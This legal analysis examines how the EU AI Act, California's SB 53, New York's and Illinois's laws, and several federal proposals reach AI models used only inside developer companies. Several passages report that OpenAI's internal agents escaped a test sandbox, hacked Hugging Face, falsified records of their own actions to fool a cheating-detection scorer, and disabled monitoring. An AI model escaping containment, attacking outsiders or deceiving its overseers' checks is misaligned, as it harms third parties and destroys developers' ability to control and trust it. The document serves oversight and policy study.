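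Signatories report their findings to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report, which they prepare before placing a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must cover the versions the company uses as well as those it sells, and explain how their safeguards and risks differ. A company that gives its staff a version with fewer safeguards should therefore have to disclose the difference. The report also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so.

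These commitments cover much of what worries people about internal deployment, but they apply to models that the company intends to sell. A research model from a separate training run might never need its own report. The commitments are also in some tension with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release from the Act. One way to reconcile the two is to say that a company that places a model on the market must have managed its risks during development. The Commission might then have to wait for the release before it could punish a failure, although the Act's separate duty to notify the Commission of a very large model can arise during training.

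### Four cases

Suppose an American developer gives engineers in its Dublin office an unreleased coding agent, which they use to work on the company's products. The Act very probably covers this system, because the developer has put it into service for its own use in the Union and the work is too product-oriented for the scientific research exemption. This alone would require little of the developer, because a coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk. Whether the model duties also apply depends on Recital 97. The case for applying them is fairly good if the model has systemic risk or the company could not provide its products without the agent, but weak if the engineers use a less capable model for occasional help.

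The developer might instead limit the agent to its staff in California, who share the resulting code with colleagues in Dublin. The developer would then not be supplying the system for its own use in the Union, and the Dublin office would not be deploying it. Article 2(1)(c) could still cover the system because people in the Union are using its output. But that provision covers systems, not models, and the recital's rule about integrated models applies only if the developer has made the system available on the market or put it into service. If it has done so only in California, it has a good argument that it owes none of the model duties. Two companies could use the same model for the same work and have quite different obligations because of where their engineers work. This difference would be hard to check, since code in a shared repository need not show which lines an agent wrote, or where.

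A company might also use an unreleased model to help build another model that it sells in Europe. The Act clearly covers the second model, and the company would have to manage that model's risks from its first large training run. The second model's report might list the unreleased model among the tools for developing the second model further, but a high-level description would reveal little about how the unreleased model behaved.

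To apply separate duties to the helper, the Commission would probably have to show that the helper was essential for providing the finished product. This link is less direct than in Weil's example of the investment company, where the model contributed to the service. A company could argue that its customers use only the finished model, and the Commission could answer that Recital 110 of the Act mentions risks from models training other models. If the helper has systemic risk and staff in the Union use it, the argument for covering it is reasonably strong, but no court has tested that argument.

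The hardest case is a model that harms an outsider during closed testing, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did in 2026. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release unless it is "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. An escape fits this definition badly. OpenAI, for example, meant to keep its agents in a simulated environment, and attacking Hugging Face was not their intended purpose.

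Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told MLex (2026) that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. It would be strange if a company lost the exemption by testing a model openly and carefully in the real world, but kept it when the model got there by accident. But this is an argument about what the law should achieve, and the exemption's wording does not clearly support it.

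The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. As a general position, this is hard to defend, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and the exemption would cover almost nothing if testing itself put the model on the market. The Commission would have a better argument if staff were already using the model for essential work when the test took place. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that judging case by case "is not enough for legal certainty", and thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption is broad enough to cover such escapes.

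### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. According to the European Commission, it also enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for systems whose provider made the underlying model. The AI Office, rather than a national authority, would therefore normally enforce those bans and rules for a developer's in-house agent. Soares reports that in July the office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

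The Commission's first known step was to ask companies for information. MLex reported that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had not asked every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

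In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen told the Act's scientific advisers that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models had covered security, including whether the models ran in environments they could not escape. That question concerns conditions inside a company, and the Act's exemption for testing may put some of the answers beyond enforcement.

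On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company, so a European victim would connect the case more clearly to the EU. A separate incident that came to light around the end of August, in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, might provide that connection.

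People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory is more promising than treating the tests as placing a model on the market, because it can rely on the lifecycle duties that a company has for a model it also sells. It would work better for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, than for the unreleased Internal Model 1, which carried out most of the attack. If OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the market in the Union, the Commission could ask whether the company had properly assessed the model's risks during the July test. To reach Internal Model 1, the Commission would have to show that Internal Model 1 was legally part of a model on the market, or that OpenAI's internal use had placed it on the market.

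There is also some disagreement about what the AI Office could do if it won. Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that the office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its ultimate power is to impose fines. He may be right in practice about a model that never left the company, because withdrawing it from the market would not stop the company's own staff from using it.

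## State laws that name internal use

Three American states have laws on advanced AI that deal with internal use more directly than the EU's AI Act does. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. New York followed with a very similar law in December 2025, and Illinois did the same in July 2026. SB 53 explicitly mentions "internal use", so recitals aren't needed to show that it covers a model only employees can use. But it requires much less of a developer before release than at release.

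### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a version that a company adapts for its own staff is still covered.

Most of the duties on internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This test works poorly for companies that use their models only internally. Because investment doesn't count as revenue, Safe Superintelligence, for example, could spend billions of investors' dollars on training and still not qualify as large.

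The Act's definition of "deploy" is also narrow. A developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Use by the developer's own staff does not count, nor does giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Letting outside specialists test GPT-4 in 2022 would therefore not have counted as deployment. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners probably would, because the partners were using it for their own cybersecurity work.

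The Act's main public disclosure is a report that a large developer must publish by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. It isn't required for a model that is never deployed.

### What a developer owes for internal use

SB 53's duties on internal use all concern very large harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

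- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages such risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

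Under the Act, the company writes its own safety standard, and the state can penalise it for failing to comply. This rewards vague drafting, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate testing" than a promise to test every model for a week before staff use it. The company must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and security details from the published version, but must keep the full version for five years.

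Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. The office does not have to approve the schedule, although the attorney general could presumably argue in court that an interval of two years was unreasonable. The words "any assessment" mean that this duty does not itself require a developer to carry out an assessment, so that requirement has to come from the developer's framework.

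Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must include a place to state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million each. It applies only to large developers, for which $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under this part of the Act.

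The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through a public records request. The office must limit access to the internal-use filings to staff with a specific need to know. The Act expressly allows the office to send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but has no similar provision for the summaries.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that exempted assessments of internal models from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers also narrowed some categories of incident to include only incidents that cause harm.

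### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws in January 2026 and found the provisions on internal use nearly identical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

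New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew the statement every two years. But the law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trained a model elsewhere and let only its California staff use it would have a good argument that the law didn't apply to that model.

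Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, so it very probably covers internal use too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

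The Illinois act's main addition is a requirement that developers retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This duty begins in 2028. If a developer's framework promises certain tests before extensive internal use, an auditor should in principle ask for evidence of them. That could make the Illinois act considerably stronger than the other two on internal use, though the developer hires the auditor and writes many of the commitments being audited.

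### How much use is "extensive"?

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in current AI laws: unclear scope, assessments done at fixed times on systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information. Their main example of unclear scope in the state laws is the word "extensively", which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines. It might refer to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it, how closely it is connected to other systems, or how much the company relies on its work.

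OpenAI's use of research agents by mid-August 2026 was extensive on any of these measures, but the early weeks of a model's use are harder to classify. Anthropic discovered Claude Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours only after staff had begun using it. A company could say that such early use is not yet extensive and postpone the review. The later review would be better informed, but staff would already have been exposed to the risks it was meant to identify.

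Kwon and Casper consider two ways to define more clearly when a company's duties begin. A legislature could look at how a system is used, including whether the company depends on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Or it could set a threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run a model. The threshold would be easier to verify, but it might not track danger well. A harmless tool that summarises meetings for every employee could exceed it within weeks, while one agent with permission to start training runs might stay below it for months.

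### A model that changes a little every day

A company usually has to keep each version of a model it sells stable for customers, but it can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools whenever it likes. Kwon and Casper worry that small changes will add up between reports.

Suppose a company assesses an internal coding agent on January 1 and sends its next summary to the state on April 1. Every night the company trains the agent on more of its own code, which makes the agent 1% better on some measure of ability. After 90 nights the agent is almost two and a half times as good on that measure, since 1.01^90 is about 2.45.

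SB 53 lets the company choose which earlier version of the agent to compare each new version with. The company's policy might call for a new assessment whenever the agent improves by 10%. Staff will never see a 10% improvement if they compare each version with the one from the night before, but they will see one on the tenth night if they compare it with the version they assessed on January 1.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure, but that disclosure is the public report that accompanies deployment. If the agent stays inside the company, even a change that the company considers substantial does not trigger a report before April 1. The summary due then might omit much of what happened in the meantime, because it has to describe assessments but not every version of the agent.

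A single number also understates the problem. Giving an agent permission to edit training code may increase the danger more than months of retraining, without changing its test scores. Staff can also copy one assessed model into several variants that then develop separately. The EU's Code of Practice deals with this somewhat better by calling for signatories to update a model's report after material changes, including access to additional tools, but the company still judges which changes are material.

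### What the states do not know

California has no register of frontier developers, so the state has to find out which companies have crossed the computing threshold. New York's register will name the companies but not the models their staff use. Both states ask for summaries but not the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no provision for independent verification in either law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which favours stronger rules, argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the Act. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which favours limited regulation, warns that companies may file a summary every quarter even when nothing has changed, and that the filings may become a formality unless the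 state analyses them well. Both criticisms seem right, since a short summary that nobody can check takes a company little effort and reveals little to the state.

The best defence of SB 53 is that it was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and lets government verify what they claim. The evidence this produces can inform later laws. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. At present, the Act does much more to trust companies than to verify their claims. This could change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Act's definitions by January 1, 2027, and has to consider whether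 outsiders can verify who is covered.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an early test of the duty to report incidents. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that all three states use the same definition. That definition covers only frontier models. Internal Model 1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably passed the computing threshold for a frontier model.

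One clause covers accessing, changing or removing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury. The agents entered production servers and downloaded private code, but nobody has reported an injury, so the clause would not apply even if they had stolen a model's weights.

Another clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attack was the right kind of event, because agents that had escaped their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But it fell far short of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Counting a smaller harm because it came from a danger that might have become catastrophic would strain the wording, since a risk of a billion-dollar loss has not really materialised until someone loses about that much.

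The clause on "loss of control" also requires death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but that alone does not satisfy the clause.

The best argument that OpenAI had to report rests on the deception clause, the only one that does not require actual harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents altered records of their own actions to deceive the automatic scorer, which was partly meant to detect cheating. A court might treat the scorer as monitoring or merely as part of the test. Escaping from the sandbox subverted a control, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deceptive.

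The deception must also take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation to measure how well its agents could exploit software. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but were not told to break into another company's servers. The test was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI either, so this exclusion probably does not apply.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 700 agents took part in an attack on a real company over several days, which is some evidence that similar agents could do far more damage. OpenAI could reply that the safeguards on its public chatbot greatly reduce this behaviour, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development and internal use, where OpenAI had switched those safeguards off.

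There was therefore a reasonable but uncertain case for requiring a report. The Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" whether the law required one. California officials thought the incident fell outside the law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

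If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days from when it traced the attack to its agents, until August 4, to report it. It told the public on July 21. SB 53's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, which is much less than OpenAI later published. A mandatory report would matter more if a company preferred to say nothing. The public can't check whether OpenAI sent a report anyway, because the Act keeps incident reports confidential.

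A later incident may fit the deception clause better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes OpenAI's October report that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were in internal use, OpenAI could not easily rely on the exclusion for evaluations. The dispute would be about whether the agents acted deceptively and how much they increased the risk of a catastrophe.

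### Enforcement

Outsiders can enforce the public half of SB 53 much more easily than the confidential half. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone could compare the public commitment with what OpenAI had published. No outsider could make a similar complaint about the internal-use summaries. The state does not have to publish how many it receives, and the annual incident report it must produce from January 2027 does not have to mention them.

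California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 allows this because it leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with the $2,500 the state is seeking, but it penalises missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a company's own framework, and has no general rule against testing a model unsafely. It also lets the attorney general seek only penalties, whereas Boone reports that California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

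The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15 states that has also asked OpenAI for information about the breach. The announcement uses the language of a product launch, saying OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, although the company never intended to release Internal Model 1.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed an amendment on monitoring models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would address the stage at which the July attack happened, and would regulate what a company does before an incident as well as what it reports afterwards.

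Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener then wrote the narrower SB 53, but he thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. When OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, the lawmakers behind all three state laws asked AI companies to agree to pace their development, with independent verification, until safety research catches up, according to Wiener's office.

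### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could also override these laws. It rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation in 2025. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that 36 attorneys general wrote a letter opposing a second proposal, to override state laws on AI risks through the annual defence bill. California also opposed an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, into overriding state AI laws. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is nevertheless emerging among states on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks.

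SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. The state could then stop receiving incident reports from developers that chose to follow the federal rule, but it would still receive their confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

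## Duties triggered by training or by the next stage of development

California's SB 53 covers a developer once it has used, or started to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A threshold like this can determine which companies a law covers, and it can also make a duty begin during training or even earlier, because a company has to reserve the chips in advance. The United States had a rule of this kind for just over a year, and the EU has one now. Some newer proposals would let a government stop a training run, or make a company wait before using a finished model to build the next.

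### Counting the operations

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. When a language model processes a token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters, also called weights. During training, it then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total number of operations in a training run is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

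Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but less than half of the 10^26 that American laws and bills use. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed 10^26.

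Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the estimate of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, although V3 competed with the leading models of its day.

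The formula covers only the main training run. Developers now also do a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the successful attempts. Generating the attempts takes computation even if the developer discards most of them. Laws differ on how much of this later work they count. SB 53 expressly counts it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, but only when done before deployment.

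Even a complete count of training compute can fail to reveal an important change in a model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the original run, but might be enough to make the model stop refusing harmful requests.

The count also leaves out computation used to run the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, so running a model has used as much computation as training it once the model has produced three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. A company can use that computation to make a model reason for longer or to run thousands of copies at once, and either can make a system more capable without changing the model's weights.

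Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that the criteria for registering models may not track risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) similarly argues that defining "frontier" models too broadly can burden fairly harmless ones. Both criticisms apply to computing thresholds, but a company can estimate computation before training starts, whereas it can't test a model's capabilities until there is a model to test. Thresholds work reasonably well for deciding which developers a government should question, but much less well for deciding which models are dangerous.

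### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, certain powerful models. Until the department set its own definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of adversarial tests.

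A company that planned a large enough training run had to report it even if only its own staff would ever use the model. The order did not let the government stop the run. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial capacity for national defence, and critics doubted that the law authorized this requirement.

The order also covered computing clusters (groups of connected machines in one data centre) with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size could complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full capacity, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40%. The government could use reports on clusters to identify who was able to carry out a very large training run, including companies that had not reported one.

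In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning these reports into a regular survey. Companies would notify it every quarter if they were doing such a run or planned one within six months, and would then answer its questions. The department had not finalised the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the duty after less than 15 months. When Biden set the threshold, it was so high that few companies had anything to report, so there is little evidence of how well the duty would have worked for today's models.

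### Notice under Article 52

The EU's current rule has a lower threshold. Once a general-purpose model's training has used more than 10^25 operations, Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that the model has the "high-impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will.

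Suppose a company reserves enough chips in January for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations and starts training in March. The two weeks begin in January, because the company knows then that the run will pass the threshold. The company can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risks despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, including after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

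The Commission learns from the notice that a model exists before anyone outside the company can use it, which it would otherwise struggle to find out. But a company with no plans to sell the model could argue that it need not send a notice, because the Act does not count models still in research as general-purpose models. A company that plans a release can hardly use this argument, since the early deadline would then have no purpose. For a company that plans to keep its model, the duty to send a notice depends on the same dispute over internal use and Recital 97 as the other model duties.

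### What the United States does now

The current federal approach focuses on release. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before releasing them. The government and AI companies were negotiating release standards by early July, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

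The government had already shown that it could act without developers' voluntary cooperation. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the combined result as a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

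Neither measure offers much control over a model that its developer keeps internal. The framework's 30-day period is counted back from a model's release, so it doesn't apply to a model that is never released. The framework would have imposed no duties on OpenAI for Internal Model 1, the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Export controls can reach further into a company, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even when both people are in the same American office. Read literally, an order covering "all foreign nationals" would include Anthropic's own foreign employees, and AI companies employ many of them. But these controls depend on who gets access, so a company could comply by limiting a model to American staff, who could then use it for anything without a safety test.

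Senate negotiators wanted broader rules that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on its wording, the duty could cover careless internal testing. But the draft bill would also override state AI laws, so it could replace the explicit provisions on internal use in California, New York and Illinois with a duty whose scope courts would have to decide. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a separate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

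### Three proposals, by trigger

Three other proposals deal more directly with work that happens before release, or without one.

| Proposal | What starts a duty | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Developing a system trained with over 10^26 operations; a government request for information | Release by a developer that has not complied |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (August and October 2026) | The end of each quarter; a material change in how far AI automates the developer's research | Development, internal deployment or outside use, through the courts |
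| Dario Amodei (November 2026) | The start of training or internal deployment; using a much stronger model to build the next | Training, internal deployment or release |

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines developers to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run of an advanced AI system. Developers would have to answer the Department of Energy's requests for information and take part in its testing programme. The tests would check for problems that can arise inside a company, such as an AI system deceiving its operators or subverting attempts to shut it down.

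The bill's fines could apply to systems used only within a company, although Kwon and Casper write that it has no enforcement mechanism for such systems. The bill bars a non-compliant developer only from deploying a system outside its custody, but it separately fines anyone who breaks that rule or the duty to participate and provide information. The fine is at least $1 million per day, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company that refused to hand over an internal model's weights could therefore face a very large fine, but only if the department knew to ask for them.

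The bill's wording leaves other gaps. It defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company halfway through its first such run could argue that it does not have one yet, even though the bill also refers to starting a run. The bill also covers only developers building a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which a company might say excludes a purely internal research tool. That argument looks weak if the company's internal agents write the software it sells nationwide.

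MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research institute concerned with extinction risks from AI, calls the bill "an exciting step" towards preventing catastrophe and praises the awareness it would give the government. The bill's programme would have to propose permanent rules within 360 days, including options for automatically monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. Such monitoring might eventually do more about hidden training runs than the duty to answer requests.

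Americans for Responsible Innovation, which criticised SB 53 as too weak, proposes a different trigger. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would require covered developers to report confidentially to the federal government, every quarter and after any material change, how far they had automated their own research. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) covers the framework the group put forward in October to give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models.

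A quarterly duty has the advantage of applying even when the government suspects nothing. In 2026, for example, OpenAI would have had to report that its agents were overtaking its human researchers in hours worked. A company could still dispute what counts as "material" between reports, and the government would need people who can interpret figures such as agent hours. If disclosure and the blueprint's other safeguards failed to prevent a serious threat, the government could ask a court to halt development or internal deployment. A judge would review the evidence before the company had to stop, which protects developers from arbitrary orders but could be slow in an emergency.

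### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has shifted his proposals from regulating model releases towards regulating what happens before them. In June 2026, he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) outlines legislation that would go much further.

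Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposes that companies assess risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and outside evaluators would work inside companies. The government could block training and internal deployment, as well as release, through a defined administrative process. Amodei also wants a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

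The most unusual part is a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. A company that had trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). In the meantime, the company could keep using its older models for that research.

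To see what the wait would do, suppose the research for the next model would take 180 days with the company's old model, and the new model makes research either two or ten times as fast. The company works at the old speed until the wait ends and at the new speed afterwards.

| Wait | Research time if the new model is 2× as fast | Research time if it is 10× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
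| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait makes the research take one and a half times as long if the speed-up is twofold, and more than five times as long if it is tenfold. The wait therefore matters most in the scenario that worries Amodei, where each model quickly builds a better one. The example leaves out computing power and the length of the training run, which would probably reduce the speed-up and so the effect of waiting.

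The 14-day row describes Anthropic's current rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

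The usefulness of a waiting period also depends on what happens during it. Claude Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviours, for example, emerged only during internal use. A rule that barred a model from AI research but let staff use it for other work could give the company time to find such problems, though the company would find some of them by exposing its own systems to the model.

The law would have to define both "significantly greater capabilities" and what counts as improving a future model. A company could make a model stronger in steps that are each too small to trigger the waiting period. Fixing a fault in the software that runs every training job is ordinary maintenance, but it also helps build future models. These problems seem manageable if the rule compares each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, and if it covers any access to training code. An outsider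 would still have trouble checking which model made a given change.

### "Regulatory capture" and other objections

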